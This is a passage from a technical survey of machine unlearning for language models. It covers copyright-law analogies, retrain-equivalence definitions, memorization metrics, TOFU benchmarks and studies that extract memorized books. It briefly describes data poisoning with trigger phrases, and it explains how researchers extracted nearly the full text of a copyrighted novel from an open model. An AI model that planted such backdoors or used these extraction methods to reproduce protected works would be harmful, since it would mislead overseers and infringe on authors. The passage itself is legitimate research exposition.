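If a model can't produce this equation in response to any prompt, it has very nearly lost the fact the equation states. It might keep a vaguer version, such as "baking soda makes gas when you heat it", but not the products and their proportions.

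The same is true of short code. A program that converts oven temperatures needs a line like `celsius = (fahrenheit - 32) * 5 / 9`, and a programmer can change little except the names. The author of a longer program has more choices, so the text can again be distinguished from the concept.

Under the merger doctrine, courts do not protect an author's wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Applying this doctrine to model testing is an inference, and the result depends on whether the unlearning request concerns copyright or safety. For a copyright request, the tester should leave out lines that have few alternative wordings. Any model that knows how to convert temperatures will write much the same conversion line, whether or not it saw a book containing it, so producing that line is weak evidence of memorization. For a safety request, a test of exact text reveals the most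 about the concept when there are few ways to express it. The tester should still try every standard notation, because chemists can identify a compound by its name, its formula or a drawing of its structure.

Even when an idea and its expression merge, as in an equation, suppressing the text is different from removing it. A model that no longer prints the equation after one prompt may print it after another, in which case it retains both the text and the concept.

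### Objections to the analogy

Courts normally compare two works and don't consider what anyone has retained. Knowing a novel by heart doesn't infringe its copyright, so a legal standard may seem irrelevant to what a model retains internally.

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) say that copyright law has never had to decide whether stored information that might or might not produce a similar output is itself a copy. They predict that American courts will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this the most likely result under current law, but unsatisfying as policy. A tester who prompts a model and compares its outputs with the original is collecting the evidence such a court would need.

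German judges have already reasoned in a similar way. In 2026 the Munich court that had ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics also ruled against Suno, a company whose model generates music. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court held that the model copies songs because people can get them back out, and compared it to JPEG and MP3 files, which also lose some detail. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the OpenAI ruling as under appeal. The reply is limited, though, because these rulings concern whether a model contains protected expression and offer no standard for deciding when a model has lost a method or a skill. For a safety request, the analogy therefore provides only a way to organize the tests.

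Another objection is that nobody can reduce legal similarity to a formula. Cooper, Bogen and colleagues agree that no measure lets a program decide, for every work, which outputs are too similar. For instance, copying a colour scheme may be a problem for some pictures but not others.

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, have come closer to a formula than this suggests. In their proposal, the person claiming infringement writes a computer program that generates the disputed work from the original. The defendant writes one that generates it without the protected parts of the original. Each program $M$, working from its permitted input $b$, has a cost:

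$$C(M \mid b) = \min_{t}\,\big\{\,|M| + \lceil \log t \rceil\,\big\}.$$

Here $|M|$ is the length of the program and $t$ is a number of steps sufficient for it to produce the work. The value for the defendant's program minus the value for the claimant's measures how much the protected material helped.

For an exact copy of the bread recipe, the claimant's program can be a single instruction to copy the paragraph. The defendant's program may use the quantities and steps but must also contain the details about the cat, the teenager and the smell of October, so the difference in length is large. For a bare list of the same quantities and steps, both programs are short and the difference is close to zero. The measure also works on translated or reordered text, where a simple count of changed words fails. Scheffler and colleagues found that it agreed with the rulings in several landmark cases.

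Measuring similarity by comparing results with and without the protected material still requires judgement, because a court must first decide which parts of the original are protected. The court must also decide questions such as fair use, which the measure does not cover. An unlearning test can divide the work in the same way. People decide what the request covers, the tester chooses a measure before seeing any outputs, and the result is a degree of similarity rather than a verdict on infringement. The legal comparison also resembles comparing an unlearned model with a retrained reference, since both try to isolate what access to the original contributed.

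The choice of levels is also open to challenge. Learned Hand thought nobody could fix the boundary between idea and expression, and the same problem arises at a higher level of abstraction, between the bread recipe's method and general baking knowledge. "Use very little yeast and wait a long time" could be either. A model that still gives this advice has failed the safety request if the advice is part of the recipe's method, but has only kept a general skill if it is something any baker knows.

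Cooper, Bogen and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with Spiderman. If a developer removed every copyrighted picture of him it could find, photographs of people in Spiderman costumes would remain. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, or the colors red and blue would remove far too much. They conclude that drawing the boundary involves difficult and possibly arbitrary trade-offs, and that researchers should evaluate a method against the specific legal or policy regime it is meant to serve.

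A tester can't avoid this choice, but can disclose it by publishing the levels and questions in advance and reporting a separate result for each level. Someone who thinks the long rise belongs with the general skill can then move that question and see whether the conclusion changes, which a single pass-or-fail result wouldn't allow.

The last objection, that expression in law covers more than verbatim text, is a serious problem for tests that measure only copied wording. The four-level plan partly addresses it by testing the author's telling separately. But a recipe is an unusually easy case because nobody owns its quantities and steps. In a novel, the corresponding level would be the sequence of events, which the author may own, so a tester would have to look for unprotected material at a more abstract level, in themes and stock situations.

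In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) tried to measure this wider kind of expression. Drawing on EU copyright law and literary theory, they wrote instructions for a language model to judge how similar two texts are in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and fictional setting. Scores run from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (nearly identical). They then fine-tuned small Llama 3.2 models on questions and answers drawn from historical Dutch literature, in Dutch and in English translation, and used NPO to make the models unlearn part of it.

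After fine-tuning, the models scored close to 1 on every kind of similarity. Unlearning reduced word overlap with the targeted passages to almost zero, but similarity in style and content fell only to about 0.2 or 0.3. A test of copied wording would have missed this remaining similarity, though not all of it necessarily came from the books. The English model already scored about 0.2 for style and content before fine-tuning, so the books may account for little of its remaining similarity. The Dutch model started below 0.1, so its remaining similarity is stronger evidence that it retained something from the books. These scores are not legal findings, because Scharrenberg and Sun chose the weights for each feature by judgement and say that legal experts still need to establish how the scores relate to infringement.

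## What a perfectly retrained model would still know

Copyright law offers one standard for what a model should lose. Researchers who study data deletion use another, under which an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from a reference model retrained without the forget set. A model can meet this standard perfectly and still answer every question about the forget set if the rest of its training data contained the same information, even though the standard covers the whole model rather than a few outputs.

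### The formal definition

Training involves chance. The starting weights are random, and so is the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. An unlearned model therefore can't be expected to equal one particular retrained model, and the standard compares probabilities instead. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual version, which borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about any one person's data. For every set $R$ of possible weights, it requires

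$$\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),F,D) \in R] + \delta,$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D),F,D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in R] + \delta.$$

Here $D$ is the full training data, $F$ is the forget set and $D \setminus F$ is everything else. $A$ is the training procedure, so $A(D)$ is the original model and $A(D \setminus F)$ is the retrained reference. $U$ is the unlearning method, which modifies the original model. $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limit how much the results of unlearning and retraining may differ. If both are zero, unlearning and retraining must be equally likely to produce any given kind of model.

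For example, let $R$ contain all the models that can continue a certain textbook page word for word, and suppose that 2% of retraining runs produce such a model. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the probabilities for retraining and unlearning may differ by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11, so between 1.8% and 2.2% of unlearning runs must produce one. An unlearning method that never produced one would fail, because 2% of retraining runs do. A positive $\delta$ would allow a small fixed difference beyond that factor.

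Yoon and colleagues allow other measures of the difference, including ones based on behaviour rather than weights, as long as the comparison is with a retrained model. Checking any of them takes a lot of compute. *TOFU* notes that the guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition involved training and unlearning more than 500 copies of a model, which is infeasible for a large language model.

### Why the reference can still answer

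Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the definition covers only the additional knowledge gained from training on the forget set. If other books explain the reaction on the textbook page, an unlearned model that can no longer explain it has forgotten too much.

Even the invented authors in *TOFU* don't avoid this problem entirely. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) tested a Llama 3.1 8B model that had never trained on the authors to be forgotten. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained specific information that nobody could have guessed from the question. The Llama model gave such information in 23.75% of its answers to direct questions, compared with 98.25% for a model trained on all the authors. When asked whether one author had ever written outside her usual genre, the model that had never trained on her correctly named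 historical fiction.

This is probably because GPT-4 wrote all 200 biographies from one template, so a model that has learned most of them can often guess the rest. The figure may be somewhat inflated, because one answer that was counted as a leak credited Baku with a rich history and a lively atmosphere, which many models would say of many cities. Word-overlap scores also don't start from zero. The two base models in *TOFU* scored 0.36 and 0.44 against the correct answers before fine-tuning on any of the authors.

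A later benchmark, *DUSK* (2025), tests this directly. Some of its questions concern facts that appear in both the forget set and the retain set, and an unlearned model has to keep answering those.

### Measuring what one passage contributed

To predict what deleting a passage should change, one has to know how much the model depended on it. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed a memorization score for this in 2020. For a training example with input $x_i$ and correct output $y_i$, the score is

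$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

The first term is the probability that a model $f$ trained on all the data gets the example right. The second is the same probability when the model is trained without that example. Feldman defined the score for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and later researchers extended it to language models.

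Two sentences from the cookbook in the previous section illustrate how the score works, with invented numbers. The first says that the water should be "no warmer than a sleeping cat". Of the models trained with this sentence, 88% complete it correctly, compared with 1% of those trained without it, so its score is 0.87. The second says that water boils at 100 °C at sea level. It is completed correctly by 99% of the models trained with it and 98% of those trained without it, because the fact appears in many other texts. Its score is 0.01. Deleting the first sentence from the training data should change the model's answer, but deleting the second should change almost nothing.

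A passage can score low even when the model can recite it. If twenty reviews quote the line about the cat, removing any one of them leaves nineteen, so each copy scores close to zero even though the model can recite the line perfectly. Retraining would make a difference only if the forget set contained all twenty copies.

Cross-influence, defined by Kulynych and colleagues in 2025, is the same subtraction applied to a different example:

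$$\text{xinf}(i,j) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j].$$

Cross-influence measures how much training on example $i$ helps a model with example $j$. Suppose the training data also includes a quiz question that asks which flour this baker toasts. If deleting the recipe cuts the share of models that answer correctly from 70% to 5%, the recipe's cross-influence on that question is 0.65. Its cross-influence on a question about why dough rises would be close to zero.

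If a passage has a high memorization score but little cross-influence, the model learned mainly its wording. If the passage instead has both a high memorization score and a high cross-influence on questions phrased differently, the model's grasp of the concept depended partly on that passage, and a model retrained without it would lose some of that grasp. Neither score identifies a concept by itself, because someone still has to choose the other examples used to measure cross-influence.

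### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. One, which they call *untraining*, is to undo the effect of the particular examples in the forget set, as in the definition above. They would reserve *unlearning* for undoing the whole behaviour or concept that those examples represent. The reference model for unlearning is trained on $D \setminus F_{\text{full}}$, where $F_{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the behaviour, including any outside the forget set.

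They illustrate this with training examples drawn as shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still gets the two circles right because the remaining data has many other circles. It gets the star wrong because few other stars are left. After unlearning, in their narrow sense, the model gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, and everything else right.

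On this account, a person who wants their data deleted is asking for untraining, and so is a publisher who wants a model to stop reciting certain sentences. Removing dangerous knowledge is unlearning. The choice between the two affects which tests make sense. A membership inference attack, for example, predicts whether a given text was in the training data. If the attack fails on the forget set, that is evidence of untraining. But a model could pass this test on ten papers about nerve agents and still be able to explain how to make one, because an eleventh paper remained in its training data.

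It also affects which methods work. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples. Those methods were not built to generalize from a sample to the rest of the corrupted data.

Yoon and colleagues want almost the reverse vocabulary, with "machine unlearning" kept for deletion alone. They class removing a behaviour as a matter of policy, because the training data doesn't settle how far a behaviour extends. For example, somebody has to decide whether a request to forget Stephen King covers his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations.

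Although their labels differ, the two papers both use retraining without the forget set as the standard for deletion, and both accept that the retrained model may still answer questions about that set. Both also treat deletion as more than losing the wording. Yoon and colleagues use the term *derived capability* for an ability that plausibly comes from the forget set but extends beyond its examples. One example is mathematical skill gained from solutions copied without permission. Another comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples that make the model misbehave, for instance whenever a trigger phrase appears.

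An unlearned model should retain a derived capability only to the extent that the retrained reference has it. Suppose a model trained on the unauthorized solutions solves 60% of new mathematics problems, and a model trained without them solves 45%. Unlearning should lower the score to about 45%. If the score stays at 60%, the solutions still influence the model. If it falls to zero, the method has damaged mathematical ability that the model learned from other data.

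Scores for single examples can miss this kind of influence. Removing one worked solution out of ten thousand would probably change nothing measurable, so each could have a cross-influence near zero even if removing all of them lowered the model's performance by fifteen points. The comparison has to cover the forget set as a whole.

The disagreement is over whether removing a behaviour has a retrained reference at all. Triantafillou and colleagues think it does in principle, but concede that nobody may be able to list $F_{\text{full}}$. Two recipes for nerve agents could represent nerve agents, toxic chemistry or chemistry as a whole, and the recipes alone don't determine which. Triantafillou and colleagues also exclude very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because too many different examples contribute to them.

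Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, favor requests to forget knowledge more strongly than either, since regulators and customers usually have no access to the training data. They imagine a carmaker that wants an image-recognition model to forget a discontinued car but still recognize cars in general. Whoever does the unlearning has to collect new photographs of that car as a forget set. Tan and Gong accept that requests like this have no retrained model to compare against.

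The definition Yoon and colleagues prefer is more precise, but it helps little with a safety request, because a method could delete the specified papers perfectly and leave the model just as dangerous. They would reply that safety is a separate objective that needs its own tests. Where retraining is too expensive, they accept substitutes, such as a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before it trained on the forget set. An earlier copy is a rough substitute, because it also lacks everything harmless that the model learned afterwards.

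I think these suit different requests rather than being rival theories. Retraining without $F$ shows what the specified texts contributed, while retraining without $F_{\text{full}}$ shows what a model would be like if it had no exposure to the concept.

### Mickey Mouse without the Disney pictures

Cooper, Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, under which photographers and artists let others reuse their work. The training data contains no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse. For the purposes of unlearning, CommonCanvas is like a model retrained without Disney's pictures at the company's request. Yet when a user enters the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it can produce an image that a court might find substantially similar to the character.

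The model learned Mickey from people's own photographs in its training data, such as holiday pictures from Disney World. As with the Spiderman costumes, the character remained in the data after one set of pictures was left out. The example is therefore weak evidence about what a model could produce if it had never seen Mickey in any form. The same problem arises when language models complete text that developers had filtered out of their training data, and when developers filter hazardous material before training.

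Cooper, Bogen and colleagues argue that a developer can't use such a model to prove that Disney's pictures played no part in an output. Even if the model draws Mickey without those pictures, other copies, or works based on the originals, may remain in the data. If a retrained model no longer draws Mickey, chance may explain part of the difference, since two models trained on the same data can also respond differently to a prompt.

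For a copyright owner, then, retraining can remove every listed picture of a character and leave protected expression behind.

### How *TOFU* makes the comparison

*TOFU* replaces the formal definition with something researchers can afford to measure. For each question $q$ about a forgotten author, it calculates a *truth ratio*:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{\hat a \in P} \pi_\theta(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{\pi_\theta(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

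The denominator is the probability that the model assigns to $\tilde a$, a reworded version of the correct answer. The numerator is the average probability of the five false answers in $P$. The exponents adjust for length, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. A low ratio means that the model still assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the false ones, on average and after adjusting for length.

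The rewording matters because fine-tuning makes the exact training sentence unusually probable. One model was fine-tuned on the statement that Carmen Montenegro "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". The test compares a paraphrase, which says that her primary literary genre is historical fiction, with false versions, such as one that names romance. A model that has lost only the original sentence should still give the true paraphrase a higher probability than the false versions, so the ratio can reveal that the model retains the fact.

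A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios for all the forget-set questions with the retrained reference's. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For instance, if 60% of one model's ratios and 35% of the other's are below 0.5, the gap at that point is 0.25. The test turns the largest gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. *TOFU* calls this p-value *forget quality*. It was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ for a model that had trained on all the authors and unlearned none of them.

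None of the four methods in the original paper reached the usual threshold of 0.05 on a forget set of just two authors, even after extra unlearning. Some reached it on larger forget sets, but the resulting models were unusable.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality depends heavily on whether it is calculated on the original answers or the paraphrases. A model can therefore appear to match the reference with one wording but not the other.

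Some papers still compare their models with the reference, including *TULIP* (2026), which presents an unlearning method. Others leave this comparison out, and the Llama 3.1 experiment shows what they miss. The right-hand column gives the average probability per token that the reference assigns to the opening of each model's answers. A low number means the reference would hardly ever answer that way.

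| Model | Direct answers containing the target information | Probability under the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on all the authors | 98.25% | 0.12 |
| Retrained reference | 23.75% | 0.86 |
| NPO | 8.50% | 0.05 |
| RMU | 4.00% | 0.0001 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain-set term | 0.00% | 0.006 |

All three unlearned models disclose less than the reference, a model never trained on the authors, and they answer in ways that such a model almost never would. Without this comparison, gradient ascent would look perfect. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* argues for reducing disclosure as far as possible, even below the reference level. This can be a sensible aim, but it suppresses information rather than removing it.

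### Unlearning from the forget set alone

Retraining uses all the remaining data, but many methods that need less compute, such as plain gradient ascent, use only the trained model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that these inputs are sometimes not enough to determine what retraining would have produced.

Their simplest example is a learner that studies numbers labelled positive or negative and outputs the smallest one labelled positive. Suppose the positive numbers are 3, 4 and 9 in one dataset and 3, 8 and 9 in another. The learner outputs 3 for both. If it must then forget the 3, retraining gives 4 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. A forget-only method receives only a model that outputs 3 and a request to delete 3 in both cases, so it can't determine which answer is right.

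The theorem turns this into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. Suppose a retrained model, after any random noise the method adds, ends up close to its correct answer 99% of the time. The forget-only method has to treat both datasets alike, and its output can't be close to both 4 and 8, so for at least one dataset it misses at least half the time. The retrained model misses 1% of the time. With $\delta = 0$, this requires $e^{\varepsilon}$ to be at least 50, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 3.9, which is a very loose guarantee. Radić and colleagues prove the general result for any number of datasets, using a related measure called Rényi divergence, and extend it to datasets that give nearly identical models.

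The proof assumes that the method works for every dataset and every deletion request up to a certain size, and that it leaves a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete. Without the second condition, a method could pass by always returning the same useless model.

A learner could escape the problem by storing more about its data. A second theorem says how much more. In simplified form,

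$$I(M;D) \gtrsim \sum_{i=1}^{K} H(W_i \mid W_{<i}, F_{\le i}) - K \cdot \text{err}.$$

Here $I(M;D)$ is the amount of information the trained model $M$ carries about its training data. $F_1, \dots, F_K$ are possible deletion requests, and $W_i$ is the model that retraining would give after request $i$ alone. Each $H$ term is the uncertainty that remains about $W_i$ given the requests so far and the retrained models for the earlier ones, so the sum of these terms counts only new information. The error term grows as the required match with retraining becomes looser.

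In a version of the number example with 1,000 data points spread over 1,024,000 possible positions, the ordinary learner's output carries 10 bits of information about the data. To support perfect forget-only deletion of up to 100 points, the model would need to carry at least 1,000 bits. "Memorization" here means any information about the data, even if the model can't recite it as text.

Two nearly identical models could both have learned the reaction on the textbook page, one from fifty books and the other from this page alone. Only the second would lose the reaction if retrained without the page. A method that has only the model and the page may be unable to distinguish these cases, and so unable to determine whether to remove the concept or just the wording.

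It is still an open question whether large language models face this limit in practice. They carry far more information about their training data than a single number does, and Radić and colleagues leave it to later work to determine whether an unlearning method could use that information. Their theorem also doesn't apply to methods that use retained data or records from training, and it doesn't rule out success on particular requests.

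Experiments on language models provide evidence of a related problem. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets, varying only when a set of safety refusals came in the sequence. They then used the same forget-only methods to make the models unlearn the refusals. Without the refusals, the training sequence was the same in every case, so all the versions of a model should have ended up alike.

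In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the effect of gradient ascent depended on the order of training. It lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusals had come first in training, but by only 2.9 when they had come last. The effect on mathematics scores also varied by more than 20 percentage points between training orders. A method that ignores the order of training therefore can't match the retrained reference for all of these models, and people who apply it to a downloaded model often can't find out what the order was.

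## Extraction studies of memorized text

The most direct test of whether a model has kept a text's wording is to prompt it with the opening of a passage and check whether it reproduces the rest. Unlearning researchers usually use this test to show that a method has worked.

### Measuring recall of a passage

The tester splits a passage into a prefix, which becomes the prompt, and a suffix, which the model should produce if it has memorized the passage. Each is usually 50 tokens long, or very roughly 40 words.

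In the older version of the test, the model picks its most probable token at every step, and the passage counts as memorized only if the result matches the suffix exactly. But chatbots usually choose each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so text that doesn't appear on this one attempt may appear on another. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, which they revised in July 2026, therefore calculate the probability of the whole suffix:

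$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

Here $z$ is the passage, with $a$ tokens in the prefix and $j$ in the suffix. Each factor is the probability of the correct next token given the passage up to that point. The model computes all the factors in a single pass over the passage, so the tester doesn't need to generate any text.

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if $p_z$ is at least 0.001. This sounds low, but the model has to get 50 tokens in a row right. To reach the threshold, the (geometric) average probability per token must be at least

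$$0.001^{1/50} \approx 0.87.$$

A model that gives every correct token in a 50-token suffix a probability of 90% passes, because the whole suffix then has a probability of $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. At 85% per token, the probability of the whole suffix drops to about 0.0003 and the model fails.

At the threshold, it takes 1,000 attempts on average to see the suffix. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1 - 0.999^n$, which reaches one half at about 693 attempts. Many memorized passages are far easier to extract. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, a Llama 1 model with 30 billion parameters gave the exact suffix a probability of 35%, so extracting it would take about three attempts on average.

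The older single-attempt test misses many passages that the probability test detects. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) applied both tests to *The Great Gatsby* with Llama 2 70B. The single attempt extracted 7.24% of the passages, while 20.91% passed the probability test. An unlearning paper that uses only the single-attempt test could therefore report that a passage has been removed when the model would still produce it in ordinary use.

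To check that the threshold excludes lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on Llama models with four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. In one, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the only extractable text was the copyright notice and some popular quotations, which appear in many other places. Every other suffix had a probability below one in a quadrillion. Because unseen text fell so far below the threshold, the test is much more likely to miss memorized passages than to count passages the model never saw.

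### Two hundred books

Cooper and colleagues applied this measure to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. They drew half the books at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, and picked the other half to include bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They moved a window through each book ten characters at a time, which produced about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book that falls inside at least one extractable suffix.

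Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, but there were exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, although it could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3.

The table shows how much results varied among three models trained on the same collection. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. The percentages give coverage at minimum suffix probabilities of 1% and 50%, both stricter than the usual threshold.

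| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

Coverage adds up short passages, each extracted with its own prompt from the book, so it doesn't show that anyone could extract the whole book in one go. Cooper and colleagues did extract *Harry Potter* in one go, by giving Llama 3.1 70B only the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and having it continue from its own output. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so their program supplied the next chapter number each time. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting.

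In these results, *Sandman Slim* scores close to zero before anyone has tried to remove it, so a low score afterwards would not show that unlearning had worked. A tester has to measure the original model first and choose passages it can reproduce.

Longer prompts can also elicit more memorized text. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A model that passes an unlearning test with short prompts may still reproduce the text when given longer ones.

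### What a score of zero leaves open

Suppose a model has perfectly memorized the bread recipe from the earlier section, and an unlearning method changes its prediction for one word. After "no warmer than a sleeping", the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.0005 and "dog" the highest probability. The probability of the whole suffix is the product of its word probabilities, so it is at most 0.0005, and the suffix no longer counts as extractable. The model would still recite the entire recipe with "dog" in place of "cat".

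The score can even be exactly zero, because in the experiments of Cooper and colleagues the model samples only from its 40 most probable tokens at each step. If one correct token drops to 41st place, the probability of the exact suffix is zero, regardless of the probabilities of the other 49 tokens.

A measure that tolerates small differences would catch the recipe with the dog but miss the same content in new words. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) extracted long near-verbatim stretches of *Harry Potter* from commercial models, up to 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also produced a good deal of newly worded text that repeated a book's plot, themes and character names, and the study rightly didn't count this as extraction. The *Game of Thrones* ruling suggests that some text like this might still contain protected expression.

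*FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset of invented documents and questions about them, separates verbatim memorization from factual memorization, in which a model reproduces a document's content in entirely different words. Models very often learned a document's facts without memorizing any of its text. This happens without any unlearning, so an extraction score of zero after unlearning can't show that the model has lost the facts.

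A high score is much more informative than a low one. If a model reproduces a long, unusual passage that could hardly have come from anywhere else, the wording is in its weights. A publisher who wants the exact text removed then knows that it is still there, and a safety team that tried to remove a written procedure knows that the attempt failed. The difficulty is ruling out other sources for the passage.

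### Completing text that nobody trained on

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every document and found the sequences that each model could complete exactly, which numbered about 150,000 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then deleted those sequences from the data and trained a new model on the rest, which is the procedure that unlearning tries to imitate.

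The new model could still complete about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word.

The filter had removed only exact copies of all 50 tokens. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text resembling some of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates every time. One sequence came from a web page about the McSweeney family crest. The same site had almost identical pages for other surnames, and the prompt supplied the name. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the design with a newer model, OLMo 2 1B, and found that many of the sequences the model could complete were software licences and similar boilerplate.

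A stricter filter deleted any text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a memorized sequence. This reduced the surviving share to about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But the filter also removed 31% of the training data, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter. Using it for a single publisher's request would delete a great deal of unrelated text.

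So even a retrained reference can fail an extraction test, and unlearning that leaves a model unable to complete any of these passages removes more than deletion requires. Liu and colleagues conclude that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a particular text. They also found no case in which a model composed a deleted passage without help from similar text or an obvious pattern. The 40% figure probably doesn't carry over to novels or news articles, because web templates have far more near-duplicates than a typical page of prose.

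Their second experiment shows that a model can learn to reproduce a text without training on an intact copy of it. They chose short texts too recent to be in the models' training data, including a Google blog post about a quantum chip and a tweet by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. They then fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text, made, for example, by replacing about half the tokens with random ones. Each copy was missing different tokens, so together the copies contained the whole text. Even a model with half a billion parameters reproduced the tweet word for word, and larger models were generally more successful.

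### Recall and general language ability

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, gave early experimental evidence against the idea that a model stores memorized passages in a few dedicated weights. They took partly trained Pythia models and continued training two copies of each on nearly the same data. One copy repeatedly saw some new passages that the other, the control, never saw.

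The control model correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens in the passages that the first model had memorized. Predicting these tokens didn't require memory of the passage, because a model that has learned English can often guess the next word of a common phrase. For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues copied internal activations from the first model into the control while it read the same prompt. This could make the control produce the next memorized token or two, but never a long run. At most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the control used its own weights for the computation at that layer. This suggests that the two models processed the text in much the same way, and that the memorized passage depended on mechanisms that the control had learned from ordinary text.

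This would explain why better models memorize more. Later versions of the same model, and larger models, learned longer stretches of the new passages. Huang and colleagues also tried passages with their tokens in random order. The models usually memorized less of these, but still memorized some. A shuffled passage has no meaning to learn, so a model can evidently keep wording without an associated concept. It can also keep a concept after losing the exact text.

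Huang and colleagues then tested three unlearning methods on GPT-Neo, a model with only 125 million parameters, using 50-token passages it had memorized. After gradient ascent, the original prompt recovered 19 tokens on average. They then tried about 1,000 variations of each prompt, made by moving its start or end or by replacing words with similar ones, and took the best result. Moving the start or end recovered 35 tokens on average, and replacing words recovered 31. For gradient ascent and a method that fine-tunes only selected weights, the share of passages recovered in full rose from 22% to 56%.

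Luck doesn't produce 50 correct tokens in a row, even though taking the best of 1,000 tries will raise almost any score a little. The passages were still in the weights, and the methods had mainly stopped one prompt from retrieving them. The third method, which disables individual neurons, worked better, limiting recovery to 14 tokens or fewer, but it often made the model repeat itself.

### Trying to remove the wording alone

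Preventing memorization during training can keep a model from reciting a book that it can still discuss. The "goldfish loss" leaves some tokens out of the training objective, so the model is never trained to predict the complete text. *Apertus* (2025) used this loss to train a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, then tested them on Project Gutenberg passages deliberately added to the training data. Recall stayed at the level expected for unfamiliar text. However, the damaged copies of Liu and colleagues suggest a weakness, since near-duplicates with gaps in different places could together teach the model the whole passage.

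*Obliviate* adapts the same idea to a model that has already been trained. With its usual settings, Russinovich and Salem target one token after every five. Suppose the model's three most probable words after "no warmer than a sleeping" are "cat" at 90%, "dog" at 6% and "baby" at 4%. The method removes "cat" and rescales the others, which makes the new targets 60% for "dog" and 40% for "baby". It then trains the model towards those probabilities, while a second loss term keeps the predictions for all the other tokens close to their original values. The model should then depart from the memorized text at several points and still write fluently.

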